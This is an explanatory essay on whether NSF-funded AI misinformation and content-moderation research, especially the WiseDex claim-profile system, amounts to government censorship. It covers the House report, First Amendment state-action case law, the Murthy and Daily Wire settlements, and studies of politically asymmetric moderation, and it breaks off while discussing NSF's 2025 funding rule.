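# The dispute over whether federally funded AI content-moderation research is censorship

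## The grants, the tools and the House report

In February 2024, staff of the US House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government accused the National Science Foundation (NSF) of funding artificial intelligence (AI) tools for censoring online speech. NSF is the federal agency that pays for much of the basic research at American universities. The staff's interim report, *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation* (the House report), is dated 5 February. The subcommittee released it the next day, when it held a hearing on AI and censorship. The staff focused on four projects: WiseDex, Co-Insights, CourseCorrect and Search Lit. NSF and the researchers replied that the work was ordinary science, meant to help platforms, journalists and readers deal with false claims.

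Part of the dispute is over terms. Content moderation means a platform's decisions to label, demote, remove or leave up what its users post. Researchers call false or misleading content misinformation, or disinformation when someone spreads it deliberately. Malinformation is true content said to mislead because it lacks context. Critics worry most about this last term because a moderator who acts on it suppresses a true statement. The House staff's underlying charge was censorship by proxy, meaning that the government suppresses speech through private parties when the Constitution bars it from doing so directly.

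After winning the House, Republicans set up the subcommittee in January 2023 to investigate what they saw as federal agencies abusing their powers against citizens. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chaired it, explained its interest in platforms in his opening statement at the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024). He cited the internal Twitter records that Elon Musk released after buying the company, White House requests that Facebook take down posts, complaints to YouTube about videos that broke none of its rules, and Amazon emails asking whether the administration wanted books removed. Jordan said Facebook and YouTube gave way because they needed good relations with the White House.

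He also named the Election Integrity Partnership, a group led by Stanford and the University of Washington whose members read posts about the 2020 election and reported suspect ones to the platforms. Jordan said the group had sent thousands of links and was created at the government's request. The House report contrasts this manual flagging with AI tools. A person has to find, judge and report each post, which limits how much any team can do. AI tools, the staff wrote in a passage that The Washington Times (2024) quoted, could monitor speech at a scale that would "far outmatch" the largest team of people, and in a way "largely invisible to its victims".

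### Track F and its money

The grants came from NSF's Convergence Accelerator, which began in 2019 and brings several disciplines together on problems of national importance. In 2021 the program opened Track F, "Trust and Authenticity in Communication Systems". In the solicitation, NSF asked for prototype tools and teaching materials that would increase citizens' trust in public information about health, climate and the news, and it singled out hackers and misinformation as threats.

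The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media* reports the House staff's figures for the grants. In September 2021, NSF gave twelve teams $750,000 each, $9 million in all, to refine their ideas and find partners. The next year it advanced six of them to a second phase and gave each $5 million, another $30 million, for the $39 million total in the House report. The four projects the staff singled out received $13 million of that. Co-Insights and CourseCorrect went through both phases and received $5.75 million each, and WiseDex and Search Lit received $750,000 each.

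NSF's letter of June 2023 gives lower sums for the second-phase teams, probably because it counts only the money committed by then, while the House staff counted the whole award. NSF often commits the money for a multi-year award in instalments, and in June 2023 the teams were still well short of the end of a two-year phase. A similar figure, $38.8 million, is a separate estimate by the Foundation for Freedom Online, reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, of everything NSF spent on countering misinformation between President Biden's inauguration and November 2022.

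Track F funded more than moderation software. The Federalist's *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025), a hostile account, describes two more of its projects. The Analysis and Response Toolkit for Trust included a chatbot that worded its replies differently when answering as a Republican and as a Democrat. The toolkit became part of a non-profit, Discourse Labs, in 2024. Expert Voices Together offered a "rapid-response system" to journalists and researchers.

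### WiseDex, step by step

WiseDex fits the House staff's description better than the other three, and the team published its design in detail in a slightly edited copy of its second-phase proposal. Resnick and Berinsky's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F* begins with the complaint that platforms enforce their rules against harmful misinformation inconsistently. In one sample it cites, Facebook failed to label 29% of the misinformation in English and 70% of it in Spanish. A general-purpose misinformation classifier either misses most violations or gives reviewers too many false alarms. Keyword searches work better, but platform staff run them on only a few topics at a time and rarely in languages other than English.

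Paul Resnick of the University of Michigan and his colleagues proposed breaking broad policies into single claims that a computer can search for and a person can recognise. They would build a claim profile for each claim, containing search terms, evidence, a jury's judgments and example posts. Their running example was the claim that COVID vaccines suppress people's immune response.

The first step would be to collect fact-checks and suspect posts. Software from Meedan, a non-profit that serves fact-checking organisations, would gather published fact-checks from more than 40 sources. The suspect posts would come from readers' tips to fact-checkers and from paid crowd workers searching Twitter and YouTube. To include a post, a worker only had to think that "some people might consider" it harmful misinformation.

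Software then suggests clusters of these posts, and a more skilled worker writes one specific claim that covers a cluster. Before passing the claim on, the worker looks for posts that make it without breaking the policy. If any turn up, the claim is too broad and needs narrower wording.

In the third stage, a subject expert assembles a casebook of arguments for and against the view that the claim breaks each policy criterion, with links to existing sources. The team hired six epidemiologists for a pilot, and they took 49 minutes on average to assemble one. A jury of laypeople deliberates over the casebook, decides whether each criterion applies, mostly by yes or no, and rates the harm from 1 to 100. On topics that divide Americans by party, the jury would include both Republicans and Democrats. Jurors could send back a biased casebook, and outsiders could appeal with new evidence.

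This procedure is more careful than the phrase "AI censorship" suggests, since people make the judgments about truth. Its weakness is that the jurors start from evidence that one expert has picked. For the vaccine claim, the pilot's epidemiologist linked to a Reuters fact-check and a page of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A mixed jury working from such evidence offers less protection than it appears to when people are arguing about the federal health agency's own advice.

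Finally, crowd workers and a language model produce search terms in several languages, along with posts that do and do not contain the claim, some with explanations. A platform could run the searches and queue the results for its reviewers. It could also send its posts through a matching service that Trust Lab, the commercial partner, planned to sell. Each platform would decide which claims broke its rules and whether to label, demote or remove posts containing them. Resnick and Berinsky aimed for 400 profiles in the first year and 1,000 more in the second.

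### What a 10% minimum means in practice

A search term needed a precision of at least 10% to enter a profile. Precision is the share of posts returned by a search or classifier that contain the claim sought. A precision of 10% is tolerable when a person checks every result, but the checking has to be very good.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search returns 10,000 posts and each reviewer misjudges 5% of the posts that contain the claim and 5% of those that do not. At 10% precision, 1,000 posts contain the claim and 9,000 do not. Reviewers correctly label 950 of the first group as containing the claim, but they also give that label to 450 of the second. Nearly a third of the 1,400 posts with that label are therefore mislabeled, even though each reviewer is right 95% of the time.

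| Precision of the search | Posts without the claim that reach reviewers | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 15% | 8,500 | 1,425 | 425 | 23% |
| 60% | 4,000 | 5,700 | 200 | 3% |

The lower two rows use the range from the team's pilot, in which annotators found that 15–60% of the tweets returned by some queries were directly related to the claim. "Directly related" may be a looser test than containing the claim, so the true figures could be lower. Resnick and Berinsky expected the matching service to do better than raw keywords, and the explained examples to make reviewers more consistent. They also planned a survey on how many wrongful enforcement actions the public would accept to catch more misinformation.

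The arithmetic leaves out the possibility that the expert and the jury are wrong about the claim itself. If the claim turns out to be true, all 950 "correct" labels are wrong, and so are the labels on every other platform that relies on the profile. The House staff's worry about scale is most persuasive here, because a mistaken profile affects every post that matches it until somebody wins an appeal, whereas a human flagger's mistake affects one post.

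### Partners, report cards and the lost bid

Several features of the plan support the critics' case. The Election Integrity Partnership was to provide a stream of misleading content about the 2022 US elections as a source of claims, so the group that flagged posts by hand in 2020 would have supplied the automated system. The team told industry insiders that WiseDex was "GIFCT for misinfo", after the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which keeps a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. The comparison is technically apt but politically alarming, since disputed claims about vaccines or elections are very different from terrorist propaganda. In the University of Michigan's public summary, *WiseDex*, the team welcomed inquiries from "government agencies" that surface claims worth profiling. A federal office could thus have suggested what to look for,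 although a jury and then a platform would each have made a decision before the suggestion affected any post.

The team also planned public report cards showing how long each platform took to remove posts, and what fraction of the posts that should have carried a warning label got one within an hour, a day or three days. The team would have graded each platform against its own policy, but a bad grade would still have put pressure on it. The House staff charged more broadly that researchers pressure platforms by publishing blog posts or papers to "generate a communications moment" when a platform moves too slowly for them.

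NSF funded only the first phase of this work. The team wrote on its University of Michigan page that the second-phase proposal was "sadly, not funded", but that it was continuing work on search terms and still welcomed clients and funders. Six potential customers, two of them very large platforms, had expressed interest in trying the reviewer tool in live use, but the proposal does not record any adoption.

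### Co-Insights, CourseCorrect and Search Lit

Meedan's Co-Insights project chiefly served fact-checkers and community groups. Meedan's website describes tools that let Asian-American and Pacific Islander users forward doubtful messages to a tipline and get back fact-checks, explanations and teaching material. Meedan's pitch to NSF was broader. According to The Washington Times, Meedan told the agency that it was using AI to monitor 750,000 blogs and media articles a day and mining data from the large social platforms, and its slides listed "undermining trust in the mainstream media" as a kind of misinformation. In November 2022 Scott Hale, Meedan's director of research, wrote to NSF about a "dream world" in which researchers could run code on the posts that platforms had removed, without seeing the posts directly. Such an archive would have let researchers test detection software. It would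 not itself have removed any posts, though better detectors do make moderation easier.

CourseCorrect, based at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was meant to help reporters, public health organisations and election officials answer false claims about subjects such as elections and COVID vaccines. Replying to speech is different from removing it, but some people will still be uneasy about public officials having a tool to correct what citizens say online.

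Search Lit, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, taught people to search for and check information themselves, and did not sort posts. The House staff objected to which people it chose to teach.

One of the four tools, WiseDex, sorted posts for platforms. Co-Insights and CourseCorrect helped people who check and correct claims, and Search Lit trained readers. WiseDex, which comes closest to fitting the censorship accusation, received $750,000, about 6% of the $13 million.

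### "The difficult responsibility of censorship"

The House staff's best document was the WiseDex team's notes for its first presentation to NSF. In them, the team described a service for platform policymakers who want to "push responsibility for difficult judgments" to someone outside the company, "by externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The staff printed the passage with gaps, and Jordan read it at the hearing as one continuous sentence. The Washington Times quoted another fragment, in which the tool would "get people off our backs for how we act on misinfo".

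The researchers used the word "censorship" themselves, so they can hardly complain when others repeat it. The House staff wrote that some researchers also privately acknowledged that fighting misinformation was inherently political and a form of censorship. Still, the sentence is a sales pitch that offers to take over a job platforms already had and disliked. It also seems to date from an earlier version of WiseDex. Resnick and Berinsky say the team first planned to give platforms sets of jury-judged examples that would make their decisions look legitimate to the public. Interviews with people in the industry showed that legitimacy was not the platforms' first concern, so the team turned to claim profiles instead. The team kept the jury, but the promise of political cover became a smaller part of the offer.

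When The College Fix asked for comment, Resnick referred it to the WiseDex website. Michael Wagner, who worked on CourseCorrect, answered that "our project censors exactly no one". That is a fair defence of CourseCorrect, but it does not cover WiseDex, which existed to help platforms act against more posts. WiseDex's bid failed, so the most censor-like of the four tools never got the money to be built at the size its designers planned. The failure does not show that NSF had qualms about the idea, since a proposal can lose a competition for many reasons.

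### Partisanship

The second charge was that the programme served one side. Jordan quoted a proposal for technologies to assist "rural and indigenous communities, military veterans, older adults, and military families", groups that the researchers thought unusually susceptible to misinformation campaigns. According to The College Fix, House staff also included conservatives and minorities in their description of Search Lit's audience. Another proposal document described people who hold the Bible and the Constitution "as sacred" and prefer primary sources to expert consensus. Jordan told the hearing that such people were the problem "according to the National Science Foundation". Applicants, not NSF, wrote those words. But the wording suggests that some applicants saw distrust of experts as a fault to correct, and a conservative taxpayer has reason to resent that.

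NSF answered that it had chosen the projects by merit review, in which outside specialists assess proposals, that Congress had asked for this kind of research, and that the agency had selected the topic in 2020, when Donald Trump was president. The Biden administration therefore did not invent Track F, but NSF issued the solicitation and made the awards in 2021 and later, so the selection date is weak evidence of what the teams did with the topic. The Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, which Trump signed in December 2020, directed NSF to support research on manipulated and synthetic media. That covers work on fakes, but it is a stretch to read it as a request for a database of false claims about vaccines. Merit review is better evidence of technical quality than of political balance, because reviewers from a field may share its assumptions.

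The Democrats mostly did not address the question. Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained at the hearing about short notice and a recycled subject, then spent much of her opening statement on Trump's plans for a second term. Three Democrats on the House Science Committee, which oversees NSF, responded more directly in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (2024), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. They compared the report to earlier Republican attacks on climate scientists and said that researchers, including students, had faced death threats, but they did not discuss the slides or emails.

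### Concealment

The documents are awkward for NSF on the third charge, that it hid what it was doing. On 2 February 2023 Michael Pozmantier, the NSF programme director, told participating universities that NSF was not responding to people "interested in attacking our programs or your projects", and advised them to ignore such requests too. The Daily Caller and Just the News, both conservative outlets, were among those that got no answer. Notes from two media-strategy sessions include advice that researchers stress the "pro-democracy" and "non-ideological" nature of their work, give examples from both sides and "use sports metaphors". The participants discussed a list of outlets to avoid but dropped it after a Michigan researcher objected to how it would look. The House staff also accused NSF of removing videos and leaving awards unannounced.

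Coaching scientists for interviews is routine, and no rule obliges a professor to talk to a hostile reporter. It is harder to defend a public agency that chooses which reporters to answer based on the coverage it expects. But it is not clear that this amounts to a cover-up, because information about both projects was public. The College Fix ran an article on CourseCorrect in 2023, the year before the House report, and the WiseDex team posted its proposal online, including the election feed and the report cards.

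NSF-funded researchers were also under investigation for much of this time. Inside Higher Ed's *Misinformation research plows ahead—but so do detractors* describes a letter Jordan sent Wagner in August 2023 and the subpoena that followed in September. In the letter, Jordan likened the grant programme to other agencies' efforts "to outsource censorship to third parties". NSF itself had handed over only about 300 pages when the staff wrote their report. The Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024) reports that Jordan subpoenaed the agency for the rest hours after the report's release, telling its director that NSF "has not produced the highest priority documents".

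## Whether paying for moderation tools is government censorship

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a platform that removes a lawful post does not violate it, even if the removal is unfair or mistaken. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court also treated a platform's choices about what appears in its main feeds as expression protected by the First Amendment. If Facebook labels a user's vaccine post, the user therefore has a First Amendment claim only if there was state action, meaning conduct that the law attributes to the government. The House staff's charge of censorship by proxy also depends on there being state action.

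### How a private decision becomes the government's

The government most clearly censors through a private party when an official threatens, openly or by implication, to punish that party unless it suppresses speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it thought unfit for the young and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists, and he pulled the titles. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the state had not formally banned any books. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York insurance regulator had offered to go easy on Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. A unanimous Court held that such conduct, if proved, would violate the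 First Amendment. It considered the regulator's power, her words and how Lloyd's would have understood them. Officials may still criticise speech, even forcefully, in the hope that others will drop it.

The law can also treat a private decision as the government's own if the government encourages it strongly enough. Two 1982 Supreme Court decisions made this hard to prove, and under them public funding alone, however large, is not enough. In *Blum v. Yaretsky*, New York regulated its nursing homes closely and paid the medical bills of more than 90% of their patients, but the Court held that a home's decision to transfer a patient was private because the state had not dictated it. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, decided the same day, the Court reached the same result for a private school that took at least 90% of its budget from public funds and had fired staff over what they said.

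Joint action requires officials and private parties to carry out the challenged act together. In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), California election officials flagged a lawyer's post through a portal Twitter had given them, and Twitter labelled it. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit found no joint action, because Twitter had applied its own rules and was free to ignore the flag.

The strongest precedent for critics of NSF is *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973). Mississippi lent textbooks to pupils at private schools, some of which excluded Black children. The Court held that a state may not "induce, encourage or promote" private persons to do what the Constitution forbids it to do itself, and it stopped the loans to pupils at the schools that excluded Black children. The ruling limited what the state could pay for and did not depend on treating the schools as part of the government.

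### The argument from "abridging"

Philip Hamburger, a Columbia law professor, thinks courts are wrong to focus on coercion. He founded the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented plaintiffs in two of the lawsuits described below. In *Courting Censorship* (2024), he argues from the wording of the First Amendment, which bars laws "prohibiting" the free exercise of religion but uses the broader word "abridging" for speech. To abridge a freedom is to reduce it, which government can do without forcing anyone. Hamburger argues that if courts look only for threats, officials will learn to suppress speech through requests, partnerships and payments. In his view, a platform's consent does not make this constitutional, because a platform cannot waive its users' rights. His earlier book, *Purchasing Submission* (2021), makes a related argument against government using money to get around constitutional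 limits.

Jenin Younes (2024), a lawyer for two conservative news outlets, applied the idea to funding when she testified to a House committee that the government had "outsourced censorship programs to private industry".

The best reply also starts from the text of the Amendment, which protects "the freedom of speech", a legal liberty, rather than the amount of speech in circulation. Nobody has a right to make Facebook carry a post, so a user whose post Facebook freely declines loses reach but none of that liberty. If every official act that led to less speech were an abridgement, a health official would violate the Constitution by persuading a broadcaster not to air a dangerous home remedy, and a public university might violate it by publishing a fact-check that embarrassed an editor into a retraction. A rule that barred platforms from taking advice would also restrict their own protected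 choices.

Hamburger's side can narrow the claim to acts that officials intend as a means of suppressing other people's lawful speech. That version is much harder to dismiss, because it excludes ordinary persuasion but covers a government that pays for suppression it may not order. No Supreme Court majority has adopted it, though, and it would make the dispute over NSF about purpose. NSF solicited tools to increase trust in public information, and the WiseDex team offered to help platforms enforce their rules against more posts.

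### One chain, link by link

Suppose NSF pays a university to build a tool like WiseDex. A platform chooses to use the tool, a reviewer decides that a post contains a listed claim, and the platform labels the post.

The coercion argument fails because platforms can choose whether to use an NSF-funded tool. NSF does not regulate social media and has nothing to threaten a company with. Critics can answer that other officials were pressing the platforms at the time, so a company might have adopted such a tool to placate the White House. That would be a good argument if there were evidence connecting the pressure to the tool, but WiseDex never got beyond interest from potential customers.

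The encouragement argument also fails, for two reasons. First, the money goes to the university, and the platform gains only a cheaper or better tool. Second, under *Blum*, the government would have to encourage the decision to label a post, and a grant officer who has never seen the post is far from doing that. The joint action argument fails for a similar reason, since no official takes part in the review.

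Whether the payment itself is censorship is less certain because of *Norwood*. The government may not order platforms to remove lawful falsehoods, so a critic can argue from that case that it may not pay for tools built to get them removed. This argument has some force against WiseDex but little against CourseCorrect or Search Lit, since the government may lawfully answer false claims and teach people to check them. *Norwood* differs in two ways, however. It involved private discrimination, which the Court observed had never received the affirmative constitutional protection that a platform's moderation does, and it rested partly on Mississippi's duty to end school segregation. A court would probably decline to extend the case to a research grant, though the question is open.

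If Hamburger's broad argument succeeds at all, it too succeeds at the point of payment, though a speaker would still need to show a later loss. A label is a weak example of such a loss because it leaves the post up and adds the platform's own speech, whereas removal takes the post down and demotion reduces its reach.

Different facts would change these answers:

| Changed fact | Link affected | Likely result |
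|---|---|---|
| An official threatens a platform that declines the tool | The platform's choice | Unconstitutional coercion, as in *Bantam Books* |
| A federal contract requires the platform to use the tool and label every match | The platform's choice and the reviewer's decision | The labels become the government's act |
| An official chooses the claims, but the platform can ignore them | Building the tool | The label probably stays private, as in *O'Handley*; the *Norwood* argument gets stronger |
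| An official chooses the claims and the platform has agreed to act on them all | Everything from the tool to the label | A strong case of joint action |

The last two rows matter because the WiseDex team invited government agencies to suggest claims. An agency that picked only one side's claims would also risk being accused of viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech worse because of the opinion it expresses. Removing the jury or the platform's discretion would have made the design legally riskier.

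### *Murthy v. Missouri*

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), which began as *Missouri v. Biden*, gave the Supreme Court a chance to say where persuasion ends and coercion begins. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued federal officials over pressure on platforms about COVID, elections and the Hunter Biden laptop story. On 4 July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty of the federal district court in western Louisiana granted a broad injunction against many agencies.

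Some of Doughty's findings are serious, though the ones given here come from the Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, and Missouri was a party to the case that chose which findings to include. Doughty found that the White House had put "unrelenting pressure" on the companies, and that Facebook had told officials it was reducing the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination but contained no "actionable misinformation". The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit narrowed the injunction but agreed with much of this, writing that the pressure likely "had the intended result of suppressing millions of protected free speech postings".

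The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, solely because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Standing requires a plaintiff to show an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, required evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic and that the platform had then suppressed a particular plaintiff's speech on it. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often used their own judgment. Jill Hines, a Louisiana campaigner against COVID restrictions, came closest to showing standing. She could barely connect some past restrictions on her speech to the White House, and she could not show that more were likely, which an injunction requires.

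Barrett also wrote that many of Doughty's findings "appear to be clearly erroneous". For example, Doughty described a streamlined Twitter process for White House censorship requests, but the record showed that Twitter had pointed an official to a portal after he complained about an account impersonating the president's granddaughter. Still, the majority did not rule that the officials had behaved lawfully.

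Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have decided the case on the merits. He thought Hines had standing and that senior officials had coerced Facebook, a company with much to fear from Washington. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* quotes the dissenters' description of the campaign as "blatantly unconstitutional". The dissenters' argument is strongest on the White House emails, and the NSF grants include nothing comparable. Alex Abdo of the Knight First Amendment Institute, who welcomed the reversal, told Salon for *Teeing up the next one* (2024) that he wished the Court had given clearer guidance on how far officials may go.

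### The March 2026 decree

The case went back to Doughty, and the Trump administration took over the defence. The parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and Doughty approved it two days later, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). For ten years, under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may not threaten Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with punishment to get protected speech suppressed. They also may not direct or veto moderation decisions. The ban covers only the plaintiffs' own accounts, and for the two states that means officials and agencies posting in an official capacity.

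The agencies may still tell platforms that a post is wrong and give them information that the companies "are free to use as they wish". Even the CDC could apparently give Facebook a list of false vaccine claims, provided no threat came with it. The parties also agreed that calling speech misinformation, disinformation or malinformation does not strip it of constitutional protection, which was already the law. The agreement does not stop a private platform from acting on such a label.

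Some opponents of moderation were unimpressed by the decree. The Brownstone Institute's *A Free Speech Victory, Sort of* points out that it would not protect critics of a war with Iran if officials pressured platforms to ban them. NSF is not a party to the decree, which contains nothing about research grants.

A settlement is an agreement that a judge approves without a trial to decide whose account is true, and this one includes a clause that it is not an admission of any allegation. The Missouri attorney general nevertheless announced that the decree "acknowledges" censorship by the Biden administration, citing a passage that only describes what the plaintiffs alleged. The introduction does quote President Trump's January 2025 executive order accusing his predecessor of censorship, but both sides wanted that language. By then, two of the original plaintiffs had left the case to take posts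 in the health department, which was a defendant.

Renée DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, argues that the government by this point "wanted to lose". DiResta helped lead the Election Integrity Partnership and was a defendant in one of the related suits, so she is not neutral, but the history supports her. She goes too far in suggesting that the decree lets the agencies keep doing "what they actually did", because the Supreme Court never decided whether any of them had made threats.

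In May, the Justice Department (2026) settled another such case, *Berenson v. Biden*, in which the writer Alex Berenson alleged that officials had induced Twitter to suppress him. The department announced no terms, though DiResta writes in *Settlements-as-Spin* that Berenson received a payment. It too concerned pressure on a platform, and it ended without a ruling that the pressure was unlawful.

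### Suits over the tools themselves

*Daily Wire v. State Department* came closest to the NSF question. The Daily Wire, The Federalist and the state of Texas sued in December 2023 over the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office set up to counter foreign propaganda. They asked the court to stop the department from funding, testing and promoting the disputed tools. They filed this request, the Texas Attorney General's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), on the day the subcommittee released the House report.

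The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) describes their complaint at length. The center had paid for Disinfo Cloud, an online catalogue of counter-disinformation tools available to more than 2,000 users, and had marketed it to social media companies. Two of the firms the center promoted, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, rated the plaintiffs' outlets as unreliable, which allegedly drove advertisers away. The Index had won $100,000 in a contest the center funded, and NewsGuard was one of three winners of another such contest, which had a $25,000 award.

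The government replied that it had never funded or promoted tools aimed at Americans. NewsGuard declared that no State Department money had paid for its ratings of domestic outlets. The plaintiffs answered that promoting the firm was enough. The State Department's alleged role in moderation is less direct than NSF's in that NSF paid for the disputed tools themselves, but more direct in that the department allegedly took the products to the platforms.

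Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the suit proceed in May 2024. At that stage he had to take the allegations as true, and he found that the platforms' use of the tools was a predictable result of the marketing. He relied heavily on the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *Missouri*, which the Supreme Court reversed seven weeks later. He also relied on Texas's interest in enforcing its law against viewpoint-based moderation, but the Supreme Court cast serious doubt on that law in *Moody* a few days after that. The ruling therefore supports critics less than it first seems to.

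The plaintiffs obtained documents. According to *Government-Funded Censor Told State Dept. Its Testing Wouldn’t Focus On U.S. Audiences* (2026), published by The Federalist, one of the plaintiffs, the center's staff assured a department official that their testing programme would not focus on Americans, then funded a trial aimed at The Blaze, a Texas outlet. The parties settled before a court could assess that reading of the evidence.

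The settlement goes much further than the one in *Missouri*. The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, 2026), which runs until 31 January 2036, bars the State Department from funding or helping develop fact-checking, media-rating or media-literacy tools intended to suppress, demonetize, downgrade or fact-check Americans' protected speech. When the department funds such tools to counter foreign threats, the grant must forbid those uses and require reasonable efforts to prevent them from happening by accident, such as limiting where a tool works. The decree's definition of fact-checking excludes X's Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections, and tools that only confirm where content came from.

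If NSF had accepted these terms in 2021, it probably could not have funded WiseDex, and it might not have been able to fund CourseCorrect either, even though CourseCorrect removes nothing. Treating a reply to a false claim like the claim's removal is hard to defend as constitutional law, because a fact-check is itself speech, but it is easier to defend as a policy about what one department will buy. The Justice Department said the government has "no business promoting and funding tools to censor domestic media or citizens". But the decree binds only the State Department, and no court has decided whether the Constitution requires any of its terms.

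*Hines v. Stamos* challenged the researchers' role. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, sued Stanford, DiResta and others in May 2023 on behalf of Hines and Jim Hoft, founder of the website The Gateway Pundit. The plaintiffs alleged that the Election Integrity Partnership and a later project on vaccine rumours had conspired with the government to censor them. The case went to Doughty, who allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence on whether they could sue.

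Doughty dismissed the lawsuit on 1 July 2026. DiResta (2026) recounts in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that Hines's posts turned up in one case file, which an analyst had marked out of scope. The Gateway Pundit appeared in nineteen files. The researchers sent some of these to platforms, but Facebook had labelled one of the posts hours before it heard from them. Platforms took no action on about two-thirds of the partnership's reports. Doughty found no factual basis for concluding that the projects had coerced any platform into censoring the plaintiffs.

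Hines appealed, arguing from the timing of events. The Democratic National Committee had sent the partnership more than 200 pages and posts, including one of her posts, a day before Facebook acted against her page. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument on 24 November, in an opinion that DiResta quotes in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). The judges found no communication about Hines between the partnership and Facebook, and Facebook had not acted against the post the committee sent.

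This is the best evidence so far against the claim that the partnership ran a mass-censorship scheme, and it comes from a judge who had been very receptive to that claim. But it is formally another decision about standing and jurisdiction, and the appeal opinion sets no precedent. Neither this case nor *Daily Wire* settles whether a research grant for a moderation tool can violate the First Amendment.

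### Who gets flagged

Doughty wrote in 2023 that virtually all the suppressed speech was conservative. Conservatives did lose more accounts, at least on Twitter. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues followed 9,000 politically active users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in October 2020 and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the pro-Trump group and 4.5% of the pro-Biden group.

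The Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. Fact-checkers may lean left, so the team repeated the analysis with ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and then from Republicans alone. The gap remained, and it also appeared in seven other datasets, drawn from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments in 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. A platform that applied a neutral rule against low-quality news would therefore penalise more conservatives than liberals.

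Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) relied on X users instead of professional fact-checkers to identify misinformation in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, published in *PNAS*. X displays a note only when users who usually disagree rate it helpful. These notes appeared on 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The researchers found no evidence that Republicans outnumber Democrats on X by enough to explain the difference.

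Unequal totals are therefore poor evidence of bias, but they do not rule it out. In a sample of 1,000 posts from each party, 100 of the first party's posts might be false and 40 of the second's. A reviewer who catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 2% of true ones will flag 98 posts from the first party and about 51 from the second, without any bias. A reviewer who is stricter with one party could produce the same totals from equal numbers of false posts. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know how often the platform misses each party's false posts and how often it punishes each party's true ones.

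Neither study measured those rates. Mosleh and colleagues did not know why Twitter had suspended each account, and the Trump group contained more accounts that were likely bots. A site's general quality is also a rough guide to whether a particular link is false. Community Notes comes closer to judging single posts, but volunteers choose which posts to write about, and people on the left and right can agree and still be wrong. Bias could also enter earlier, when a platform or a grant-funded team decides which subjects to police. An even-handed reviewer checking posts against a list of false claims about vaccines and election fraud would flag mostly conservatives and would miss false claims that were not on the list.

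## The cancelled grants and the case for academic freedom

The lawsuits over moderation tools did not settle whether a research grant can amount to censorship. Congress and then the Trump administration acted on the claim that it can anyway, and by 2025 researchers were accusing the government of censoring them.

### From subpoenas to a funding rule

The House subcommittee first sought researchers' records, including those of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme on disinformation that helped lead the Election Integrity Partnership. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia writes in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) that the subcommittee subpoenaed the Observatory on the theory that its research was itself "the censorship of disfavored speech". He writes that the Observatory lost its funding and leadership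 and wound down under the weight of the inquiry, the document demands and private lawsuits. His opinion is about visas and takes this account from a June 2024 Washington Post report, so it is weaker evidence than a finding tested at trial. Stanford later won in court, but Judge Doughty dismissed *Hines v. Stamos* two years after the Observatory's collapse, too late to help it.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14149, declaring it national policy to end "federal censorship". He described the Biden administration's work against misinformation, disinformation and malinformation as a way of pressing platforms to "moderate, deplatform, or otherwise suppress speech". He stated this as fact, although the Supreme Court had declined to decide the question in *Murthy* seven months earlier.

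NSF applied the order to research on 18 April 2025. In questions and answers published that day with the director's statement of priorities, NSF (2025) said it would not support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation, disinformation or malinformation that "could be used" to infringe Americans' free-speech rights in a way that "advances a preferred narrative" on important public questions. The statement itself was mostly about programmes for particular groups of people and did not mention misinformation.

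### Possible use as a test

Just before that sentence, NSF wrote that it would not prioritise proposals that "engage in or facilitate" unconstitutional conduct. Hardly any researcher would object to NSF judging a project by what it does, but the phrase "could be used" makes the test depend on what somebody else might do with the results.

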